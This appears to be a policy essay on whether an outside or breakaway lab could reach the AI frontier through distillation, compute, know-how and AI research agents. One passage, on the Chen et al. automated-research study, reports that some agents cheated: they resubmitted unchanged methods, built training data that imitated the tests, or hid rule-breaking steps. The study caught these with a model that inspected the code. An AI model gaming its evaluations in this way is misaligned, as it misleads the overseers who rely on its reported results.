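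The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the "core" of their development. The agencies may have private evidence, but their list of the models DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1 can't be right as written. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both came out more than six months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

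American labs use distillation too. Anthropic calls it legitimate when a company applies it to its own models, and Lambert reports that Nvidia built its Nemotron models largely on answers from Chinese open-weight models. Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, so even a company with several veterans and a very large stock of chips found it worth doing.

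### If outsiders can't query the best models

Distillation needs a stronger model that outsiders can query. R1 was ideal in this respect, because anyone can download it and read all of its reasoning. Companies with closed models have been revealing less. Google, for instance, stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning, probably to prevent distillation, and Lambert says that answers without the reasoning are very hard to train on.

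Companies can also make their models harder to distil. Anthropic says it is improving its detection, checking some customers more strictly and working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. The three agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers.

There is some evidence that safeguards against distillation work. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of its next large model, GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards were partly responsible (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). This is one anonymous source, and new American limits on renting chips abroad may add to the delay. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 that month by building on a model it already had. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*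 similarly predicts a temporary setback if American companies permanently restrict their best models, with the worst effects on independent labs that lack a big technology company's data.

An agreement could leave outsiders with more access than this or with much less. If it halted development but let companies keep selling their existing models, an outside lab could collect answers from those models for years, though the models would no longer improve. Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to fully prevent distillation while a model is on sale.

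A joint project could instead keep its best models internal or share them only with chosen customers. Frontier labs already use unreleased models to generate training data for the ones they sell, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Outsiders would then have none of the project's model answers to learn from, except those in text that its users published.

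They could still use the open-weight models already published as teachers. No company can detect the distillation of a downloaded model, and the lab can use the original method of distillation, which uses the teacher's full probabilities. Lambert thinks open models may also be easier to learn from. But the lab would have to generate the answers on its own chips. His team used millions of chip-hours for this on Olmo 3, a much smaller model than today's best. The student models would mostly stay weaker than their teachers, so any improvement beyond the last open release would have to come from the lab's own reinforcement learning and pre-training.

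## Does know-how or compute decide who reaches the frontier?

A lab that has copied all it can from papers, open weights and other models' answers still has to train its own models. Their quality depends on how much compute the lab has and on its compute efficiency, which is how much capability it gets from a given amount of compute. Know-how helps mainly by raising compute efficiency. MIRI worries about emigrants because a small team of very good researchers might raise efficiency enough to make up for missing chips. If such a team can't do that, governments would do better to track chips than people.

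### An attempt to separate the two

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much each contributes. The three researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collected 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they needed a test score and an estimate of training compute. The score comes from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test on subjects from law to physics, and they adjusted it so that random guessing earns zero. They estimated training compute, c, as

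c = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 2 70B, for example, has 70 billion weights and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ operations.

They then fitted one equation to all the models:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

- y is the score as a fraction, and the left side is its log-odds. A score of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, 73 percent is about 1, and 27 percent is about −1. Log-odds suit test scores because no amount of compute can push a score above 100 percent.
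- β₀ is a constant that sets the starting level.
- β is the amount by which the log-odds rise when compute grows tenfold. The estimate is 0.79.
- δ is shared progress. It has one value for all the models from the same period, and there are three periods. It stands for better methods that the whole field can use.
- ν is the company effect, or "secret sauce". Ten major developers each have their own value, and smaller developers fall into three groups.
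- ε is whatever remains for one particular model, such as a design that turned out badly.

Because the terms add in log-odds, the researchers could convert each one into an equivalent change in compute. Between the first period and the last, δ, the term for shared progress, rose by 0.692. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5.

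Compute grew far more than that at the frontier. The best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2 percent. The best of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6 percent and, by the researchers' figures, used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute. The two scores differ by 2.5 in log-odds. Compute alone accounts for a rise of 2.9, shared progress for 0.7 and company effects for 0.3. The leftover term subtracts 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than predicted from its size and maker. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier.

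Company effects matter more for smaller models. DeepSeek comes out 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times. Within one company, after allowing for size and date, a model near the top of the range turned compute into test scores 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. Over the same two years, the compute a major developer needed for a modest score of 15 percent fell about 50-fold, and shared progress and company effects contributed about equally.

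The equation can also show how much lower a lab's score would be if it lacked either input. Suppose a well-run lab trains a model that scores 50 percent, so its log-odds are 0. A lab with the same know-how and a tenth of the compute would have log-odds of −0.79, or a score of 31 percent. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the estimates for the 61 largest models from major developers.

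| Lab | Score, using all 809 models | Score, using the 61 large models |
|---|---|---|
| Same compute and know-how | 50% | 50% |
| Same compute, without two years of shared progress | 33% | 31% |
| Same know-how, a tenth of the compute | 31% | 39% |
| Lacking both | 19% | 22% |

On the full data, lacking the 7.5-fold efficiency gain from shared progress hurts about as much as lacking nine-tenths of the compute. It hurts more among the large models, where a tenfold increase in compute is worth only 0.467, so the same method puts shared progress at about 50 times the compute instead of 7.5. The large models most resemble what an outside lab would want to build, but there are only 61 of them, and errors in the compute figures tend to make compute look less useful than it is.

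### How much weight the result can bear

Some of those errors may be large. Closed companies don't publish their training compute, so the researchers used outside estimates for 16 models. The estimate for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, is eight times the largest run Epoch AI knows of. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Even the top of both ranges, with the chips running at 35 percent of full speed, gives only about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. With that figure, compute would account for a rise of about 2.2 in log-odds instead of 2.9, which is still most of the improvement.

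Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the outside estimates. In that version, DeepSeek-V3 became the best model, and compute was still the largest contributor, at 1.5 compared with 0.7 for shared progress. The contributions don't add up to the stated total, so the exact shares are doubtful.

The analysis rests mainly on one test. A second test, of hard mathematics problems, gave similar results at the frontier, with a somewhat larger role for company effects. The data end in March 2025, and the researchers left out reasoning models because they couldn't measure the compute these models use while answering. Leaving them out makes compute look more important, since reasoning was the period's biggest improvement in method. R1 matched o1, and Epoch AI guesses that it took about a tenth as much compute to train.

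The company effects are the weakest part of the evidence on know-how. They include everything a company does consistently well, so better training data counts as know-how as much as better engineers do. Microsoft's models from those years were mostly the small Phi family, trained partly on text generated by stronger models. Many of the 809 models are fine-tuned versions of someone else's model, and the small developers who made them may never have pre-trained anything. For OpenAI and Anthropic, whose former staff a new lab would most like to hire, the estimated advantages are roughly tenfold and ninefold, but the margins of error are so wide that there could be no advantage at all.

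A more basic difficulty is that every lab that trained a very large model in these years already had people who knew how to do it. No inexperienced team had 50,000 chips to serve as a comparison. The study therefore shows that competent labs with more compute built better models, but not how much compute would help a lab without competent staff.

### Finding out by experiment

A lab has to find out by experiment what it doesn't know, and experiments use compute. Suppose its engineers are considering 20 changes to their training recipe, and one test takes a hundredth of the compute of the final run. Testing each change separately would use a fifth of the final run's compute. But two changes that help separately can do harm together, and testing all 190 pairs would use nearly twice as much compute as the final run. If a veteran can rule out 15 of the changes from memory, testing the other five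 separately and in pairs would use only 15% of the final run's compute. Real labs don't test every pair, so the example exaggerates the savings, but it shows why a veteran's memory helps most at a lab with few chips.

Final runs took less than a quarter of research computing at all three companies that Denain and Wu compared, which suggests that developers do a lot of testing. The share was higher at MiniMax than at OpenAI and Z.ai mainly because of Hailuo 02, a large video model. Without the Hailuo models' final runs, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, close to Z.ai's, but this calculation overstates the role of experiments because it still counts spending on Hailuo research.

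Followers thus seem to do nearly as much experimenting as OpenAI in proportion to their size, although they can read its announcements and query its models. But Z.ai spent only $216 million on research computing in a year and MiniMax $141 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion. A rich government could afford Z.ai's budget, but it would also need to find someone willing to rent it the chips.

These shares are only a rough guide to the cost of missing know-how, because not all of the remaining money is spent on experiments. Experiments also leave chips idle more often, so they account for a smaller share of operations than of spending. The OpenAI total comes partly from documents the company showed investors in September 2024, before the year ended.

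Inventing a new method can take little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100 could do in about two days. Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no operations because they were faster ways to do the same calculation. A group with eight H100s, which would cost about $140,000 in total to rent for a year, could have developed half of the 36.

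Barnett works at MIRI, and his conclusion supports MIRI's case for banning some research as well as capping compute. He counted only successes, and only the experiments that their inventors published. Many papers didn't test the idea at large scale, so someone else had to do that later. A group with eight H100s could have invented half of these methods, but it couldn't have learned that they would work in a model the size of Llama 3, or which of the hundreds of other published ideas to ignore.

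Among the improvements that needed substantial compute, the number of operations used also grew about two and a half times a year. If that growth continued, a typical one in 2028 would take 10²⁴ operations, or about seven weeks on 1,000 H100s. Researchers with more chips may run bigger experiments than they need, and Barnett thinks a shortage would push them towards experiments that use less compute.

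The improvements that matter most may be few and already public. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its estimated gains in efficiency between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. Developers switched from an older kind of network to the transformer, and adopted the balance between model size and training data from DeepMind's Chinchilla study. The percentage is of the logarithm of the gains, so if efficiency had improved 1,000-fold, the two changes would account for a factor of about 440 and everything else for a little over 2. The estimate extrapolates from smaller experiments and doesn't cover reasoning models, but it suggests that a newcomer can get most of the older progress from two published papers.

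Both changes also save more compute in larger training runs, so a lab with few chips gains less from them than a lab with many, even if its staff understand them equally well. Economists call two inputs strong complements if a shortage of one makes extra amounts of the other nearly useless. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises this possibility for AI systems that do research, which might achieve little more as they improve unless they also get more compute for experiments. The same would apply to a brilliant human team that emigrated to a country with a few hundred chips.

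### Can a lab with a tenth of the compute keep up?

Epoch AI has considered how a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute might close the gap. The lab could invent better methods, copy the rivals' methods, or train on their models' answers. Each of these helps it catch up only if it gains more than the rivals do, because a method that helps both sides equally leaves the gap tenfold.

A smaller lab has some advantages in inventing new methods. It has to be thrifty, and it can try an unproven idea because a failed run costs it less. DeepSeek developed a way to reduce models' memory use and a simpler form of reinforcement learning, and other labs adopted both. But rich labs can test more ideas and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models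 all came from OpenAI or Google.

Large companies also copy small ones, by reading their papers and hiring their staff. Training on a stronger model's answers favours the follower, but probably by several-fold rather than tenfold. Epoch AI concludes that labs with less compute probably can't fully make up for it, though a breakthrough as large as reasoning could change that. The argument is mostly informed judgement, and its writer concedes that the evidence is limited.

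It also assumes that the rivals keep going. If they halted, the outside lab could make up for having fewer chips by training for longer. Training Grok 4 in three months would have taken about 260,000 H800s, so a lab with 26,000 could do the same number of operations in two and a half years. That would be too slow in a race, but acceptable to a government with ten years to spare. The lab would still need additional compute for experiments, and enough replacement chips to keep the run going.

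A joint project that kept growing would be much harder to follow. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI's own chip capacity grew 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

### What Chinese labs say about chips

Chinese labs are the best example of good staff running short of compute. Lambert found plenty of able people at the labs he visited, and he reports in Interconnects that all of them said the lack of Nvidia chips was limiting their progress. On a panel in March 2026, the heads of Moonshot, Z.ai and Xiaomi's MiMo lab warned of a compute crunch (Trivium China, *China's AI leaders warn of compute crunch*, 2026). Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

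Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

The shortage has also affected customers. Caixin Global's *Computing shortage forces Chinese AI firms to ration services* (2026) describes outages, rationing and higher prices at MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai in April. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers for Kimi K3 in July. According to Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage*, Moonshot had built the model with capacity from several cloud providers and was looking for more Nvidia chips to build the next one.

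Moonshot still came close to the frontier. Its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of working through a computer's command line. Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (roughly "Kimi's sorrow", 2026), a Chinese business article, puts that very near Claude Opus 5.5. The article says that research and customers now compete for the same chips, so each technical success becomes an expensive burden. An outlawed lab with few customers could use a larger share of its chips for research than Moonshot can.

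Chinese-made chips have only partly eased the shortage. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by Blablová and Rahman, finds that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia. Epoch AI's best guess, in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, is that Chinese labs often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. Z.ai did train an image model entirely on domestic chips in early 2026. A host country with neither Nvidia's chips nor its own chip industry would be worse off than China.

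The labs' managers have reasons to blame chips. Doing so is more comfortable than blaming their own decisions, and it supports the case against American export controls. But Moonshot's forecast is specific enough to be useful. The Business Times reports that the company usually leaves about six months between major releases, and expects this to become a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. Its staff would know as much as before, so the delay would come from the lost compute.

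### Labs with many chips and weaker models

If compute alone decided who reaches the frontier, the labs with the most chips would always have the best models. Epoch AI has estimated how many chips, in H100 equivalents, five American labs were using at the end of 2025.

| Lab | Median estimate | Likely range | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | One of the three leaders |
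| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | One of the three leaders |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | One of the three leaders |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Behind the leaders |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Behind the leaders |

The three leaders had the most chips, which fits the MIT result. But Anthropic kept level with OpenAI with about a third fewer chips, and the range for its chip count overlaps almost entirely with Meta's. Meta trailed even after hiring dozens of veterans. The order could also partly reflect success, since a company with popular models earns the money to rent more chips. SpaceXAI now rents some of its data centres to customers including Anthropic and Google.

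SpaceXAI is the clearest case of a lab whose results don't match its compute. Grok 4 had the largest known training run, and Epoch AI thinks that it and Grok 3 were probably inefficient for their size. Several Chinese labs have built models in the same class with a small fraction of SpaceXAI's chips. A lack of veterans can't be the reason, because the company had experienced founders. Bad technical bets or a rush to release are more likely, and a new lab could make the same mistakes.

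Extra chips can make up for such inefficiency up to a point. A lab three times less efficient than xAI would need about 780,000 H800s instead of 260,000 to match Grok 4 in three months. One that was 7.5 times less efficient would need nearly two million, more than OpenAI was using for everything at the end of 2025. For a model a hundredth of that size, such as R1, the same inefficiency would raise the need from about 2,000 chips to 15,000, which a rich government might be able to buy.

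## Can AI systems stand in for missing experts?

Mistral's small team built its first model in 2023, before AI agents could do much of an engineer's work. A lab that started now could give some of that work to agents, so head counts from 2023 may overstate how many people it needs. The difference depends on the job. Agents now write code well, and they run experiments well when the results can be scored. During 2026 they also became good at choosing the next experiment in small studies. They are still poor at judging which research is worth doing.

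### Writing the code

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides good evidence on coding, though it was mainly about something else. It gave AI research problems to 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, and didn't let them write any code. The experts described each experiment in ordinary words, and a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the program, ran it on one H100 chip and reported the result. Another model sent back descriptions that were too vague to carry out. In the last quarter of their chip time, the experts had 69 percent fewer descriptions rejected per proposed experiment than in the first quarter. They seem to have learned to direct an agent within about 67 working hours, the median time they spent.

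The study covered only programs that run on one chip, so it provides no evidence on whether AI can replace the engineers who keep thousands of chips synchronized.

A new lab also needs large programs, such as the recovery tools that a breakaway lab's founders would have to rewrite from memory. One developer, Theo Browne, tests new models by having them rewrite TypeScript, a widely used programming language, in Rust, which produces faster programs. *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, reports that he has spent over $300,000 on model fees for this project and that a seven-day test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra made no progress. Browne still thought the model wrote much better code than earlier ones and found problems that others missed. One person could hardly have attempted this in 2023. But the fees come to nearly a year's pay for a junior researcher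 at OpenAI, and this is one developer's account.

Rewriting an existing program is a fairly easy large job to give AI agents, because the old program shows what the new one should do. A lab that had kept or stolen a company's code could have agents adapt it to whatever chips it had, then compare the two versions. Without the code, someone would first have to know what the program should do.

Agents do worse when nobody has specified the job precisely. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. An experienced engineer would probably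 notice that an agent had done the wrong job, but a beginner might build on the faulty work.

### Running experiments

Researchers at Anthropic have used AI agents to carry out the whole research cycle, from reading papers to testing results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, in small open-weight models. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained the model for about half an hour on one H200 chip and submitted it for scoring. It then checked a shared forum and a ranking of the other agents' attempts before starting again.

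The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

Here the baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five tests. A geometric mean multiplies the numbers together before taking a root, so a method that brought no improvement on just one of the tests scored zero overall.

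The best methods worked for all ten behaviours, including on tests that the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so five of them working for the full 48 hours cost less than $1,000. The researchers earned $150 an hour.

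The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't revise their methods after seeing the results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. The researchers might have done much better with 150 attempts.

For a lab without veterans, a more important result is that starting from a researcher's idea didn't help the agents. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that began this way with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. On these problems, at least, the agents could find a good starting point in the published literature.

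In an early follow-up, an agent post-trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples and came close to the released model on the same ten behaviours. Published post-training recipes use hundreds of times as much data. If the method worked for ordinary skills too, a newcomer would need far fewer people to write and check examples, but the researchers have tested it only on these ten behaviours.

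The agents also needed monitoring, because 2.4 percent of the 1,601 runs involved cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would raise its score. Others built training data that imitated the tests, or hid a step that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues had another model inspect the code, and they have published their system, so a lab of beginners could copy the safeguards. The lab would have more trouble writing safeguards for a new problem, because somebody has to think of the likely ways to cheat.

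### Choosing the next experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn were mainly interested in how well models choose experiments. They wrote eight research problems and kept the details secret so that no model could train on them. They published one problem they didn't use as an example. In it, the researcher has to choose 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them makes as few errors as possible. This is a small-scale version of the data work that Meta did for Llama 3.

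Models and experts each had 40 hours of H100 time per problem and gave their instructions to the same coding agent. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much chip time each side needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's chip hours / model's chip hours

If a model takes 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours on the same chip, its multiplier is 2. This doesn't mean that the model could manage with half as many chips, because a longer run gives more chances to learn from each result.

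| Who chose the experiments | Compute multiplier | Likely range | Final score compared with the best expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Best human expert | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | 0.59 | 0.33 to 1.49 | 0.89 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |
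| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.19 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 beat the best expert at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's attempt ($282 compared with $9,123). The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, and Opus 5.5 finished only 14 percent ahead of the experts. So the models' main advantage was reaching a good answer quickly.

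A veteran saves compute partly by knowing how an experiment would turn out. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested models on this skill, asking them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. A naive guess that repeats the last score gives a baseline error, and random variation sets the smallest possible error. The best models closed about half the gap between the two. At the current pace, models would close 90 percent of it by late 2030.

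The strongest experts still had some better habits than Claude Fable 5.1. They began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Humans also usually changed one thing at a time, as Hugging Face recommends. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run and often made several changes at once. A lab could write these habits into its agents' instructions if it had one person who knew them or one good manual.

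None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn checked contained a new component. Both the models and the experts mostly tuned or combined published methods. The lack of new components would matter to a lab trying to surpass an existing model, but hardly to one trying to match it.

Real research problems are also messier than these. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. Hugging Face's new optimisers failed in larger runs, and the test can't show whether a model would foresee that kind of failure, because every problem fitted on one chip.

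### Judging which research is worth doing

TasteVal gave the models their problems, but choosing a problem is a separate skill. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tried to measure it for AI safety research. A model wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The paper estimates that another researcher would pick the higher-scored proposal 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

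The other models scored between about 41 and 60 percent, and Baig and colleagues couldn't distinguish any of their scores from chance. These models included Kimi K3, which had done fairly well at choosing experiments, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

The test has weaknesses. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers' agreement rose from 53 to 68 percent when they discussed the proposals and kept only confident judgements, but the models had no discussion stage. Fable 5 scored 69 percent when it compared proposals that answered different questions. A better procedure might therefore bring models closer to the experts.

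The standard is also what experts preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time before discussion, so one veteran's first impression of an idea can't be very reliable. A lab that wants good judgement about research directions would probably need several experienced people who can argue with each other.

More compute doesn't seem to help models judge better. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with what human researchers in the same fields went on to do. The agents often found the general directions but were much worse at turning them into the concrete approaches that people pursued. Using up to 17 times as many agents improved the match, but it stayed well below that of human researchers. Agreeing with other researchers isn't the same as being right, but a fast follower mostly wants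 to find the approaches that others will find useful.

Models that program well may still have poor judgment. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests how well models choose between two options partway through a long task. It reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash came fifth of 11 models on a programming test but tenth on this one, while GPT-5.5 came eighth on the programming test and second on this one. A lab that picked its agents by their programming scores could end up with agents that have poor judgment.

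Any of these results could soon be out of date. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models and found that 44 percent no longer held for recent models. But the findings that still held were mostly about models' preferences and judgement, so poor research judgement may take longer to disappear than poor arithmetic did.

### Can a model carry unwritten know-how?

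A language model is trained on most of what practitioners have published, including the Hugging Face playbook, the OPT logbook and many forum arguments about why a run failed. Few engineers have read all of it, and a beginner can ask the model about a problem without knowing which document covers it. This is still codified knowledge, but models may also be able to put into words some of what experts can't.

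In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) studied this in maths tutoring. They had 700 short exchanges in which a primary-school pupil made a mistake, each with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. They showed GPT-4o examples and asked it to write down the steps the experts seemed to follow. Earlier researchers had interviewed expert tutors about the same task and produced a three-step guide.

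About 450 people with no experience of tutoring maths then wrote replies to pupils' mistakes. Some had steps that the model had drawn from the exchanges, some had the experts' guide and some had no guidance. People with the model's steps came closer to the experts than people with the experts' guide, which suggests that the experts did things they hadn't mentioned in their interviews. The task was narrow, though, and a model scored the replies. Experienced tutors checked its scoring on a sample of 40 exchanges.

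The method needs a record of what the experts did, which for an AI lab would be years of experiment logs, code reviews and messages about which results to trust. Companies seldom publish these records. A company that moved abroad with its files could use a model to turn them into guidance for new staff. A breakaway lab would have only its founders' memories and the few public logbooks.

Even complete records would leave something out if Collins is right that some tacit knowledge belongs to a community and changes with it. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, apply his three kinds of tacit knowledge to a machine memory that two of them help to sell, and conclude that it lacks this collective kind. They also argue that AI now produces results that people can check but nobody understands well enough to teach or extend. Chen and colleagues' agents had a small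 community, with a forum where they built on each other's work. But they had only the literature and their own few hundred results to draw on, whereas a researcher in San Francisco or Beijing also hears what other labs tried last month.

Agents could also slow the training of new staff. Chuma and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers who learned a new software library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned it unaided. If Hugging Face is right that people learn model training by doing it, a lab that left most of the work to agents might get good results early on but have nobody who could repair a failing run two years later.

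### Who gains more

An outside lab could rent a closed model or run an open-weight one. Closed models make better agents, but the lab could rent them only as long as companies were willing to sell access, and they refuse some tasks. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight TasteVal problems, and Jaffe and Sherburn left out Fable 5 because it refused most of them. Under an agreement, companies would have strong reasons to make their models refuse this kind of work.

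A downloaded open-weight model is safe from such changes, but it is weaker. In TasteVal, Kimi K3 needed about twice as much chip time as the best expert to get the same result, and about five times as much as Opus 5.5 did. No beginners took part, so we don't know whether a lab of new graduates would do better or worse than K3 on its own. If they would do worse, K3 would already be an improvement, and a lab with spare chips could run the extra experiments K3 needs.

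The agents use compute as well. An average Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282, including about $100 for 40 hours of chip rental, so most of the money went on the models. The models' share would be smaller in experiments on hundreds of chips. A lab that runs its own agents also needs enough chips to hold the model. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would fill the memory of at least 20 H100s, although one copy can serve many agents at once.

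Established labs can get more out of AI agents because they have unreleased models, records of their own past experiments and far more chips. Epoch AI points out that they can also run more copies of the best models than their competitors can. It describes the gains so far as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" but expects them to grow within a few years, which could widen the labs' lead even if the difference in compute stayed the same.

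If members of the agreement continued development in a joint project, agents would therefore probably widen the project's lead over an outside lab, because every improvement in them would help the project first. The outside lab would get weaker agents, get them later, and have fewer chips to run them on.

A halt would change this, because the members' agents would no longer be doing frontier research. An outside lab could then use the last open-weight models to do most of the coding and routine testing needed to rebuild something that already existed. It would need fewer engineers than Mistral did, and perhaps fewer veterans, since one veteran could direct agents that do the work of several junior staff. Its veterans would mainly decide what goes into the large run, look for faults that appear only at scale, and check whether the agents' results were real. A lab with no veterans would have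 to rely on its agents for those decisions, and the evidence that agents can make them is weak or nonexistent.

The date of a halt would matter a great deal. Moonshot's multiplier rose about fivefold between Kimi K2.5 and K3, so a halt one model generation later could leave outsiders with a much more capable research assistant. If the last open models could also judge research directions as well as experts, stopping veterans from emigrating would achieve much less.

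## Can rules keep people and know-how from leaving?

As long as AI agents can't make those decisions well, governments have some reason to keep experienced people away from an outlawed lab. How well a rule can keep know-how from leaving depends on whether people take it in a file or in their heads.

Code, training data and weights belong to the employer, and a departing employee has to copy them to take them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights would fill about 1.6 terabytes at one byte each, so copying them would leave traces that a careful company could find. But an engineer will remember the proportions of a training data mixture and which optimiser failed at full scale. American trade-secret law generally protects a company's secrets even if a former employee has only memorised them, but it doesn't protect general skill, because that belongs to the worker. A court would have trouble telling secrets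 from skill, since a good engineer might have made the same choice without knowing the secret.

### Could a whole company leave the United States?

Redwood Research argues in five steps that a frontier company probably couldn't:

1. To escape American control, the company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property. If it kept renting American data centres, the government could still cut it off.
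2. The president can block the chips, money and intellectual property without asking Congress. Moving chips abroad counts as an export even if the company sells nothing, and the president can add items to the export control list at will. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets him freeze assets and block transactions in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad.
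3. The company couldn't go secretly, because hundreds or thousands of staff would have to coordinate the move.
4. It couldn't abandon its American assets and start again. The government could threaten any chip-maker that supplied it with the loss of American equipment and software, and any bank that does business in the United States would have to refuse it. What its staff remembered would probably not be enough to compete.
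5. The government would want to stop it. The White House has called AI dominance a "national security imperative", and Redwood Research expects resistance even to a move to an allied country.

The argument leaves out the staff. Redwood Research concedes that these measures probably wouldn't stop individuals from leaving with their own money, and the emergency powers law forbids the president to use it against ordinary travel. The essay still predicts that a clear mass exodus would provoke a stronger response than the trickle of people to Mistral.

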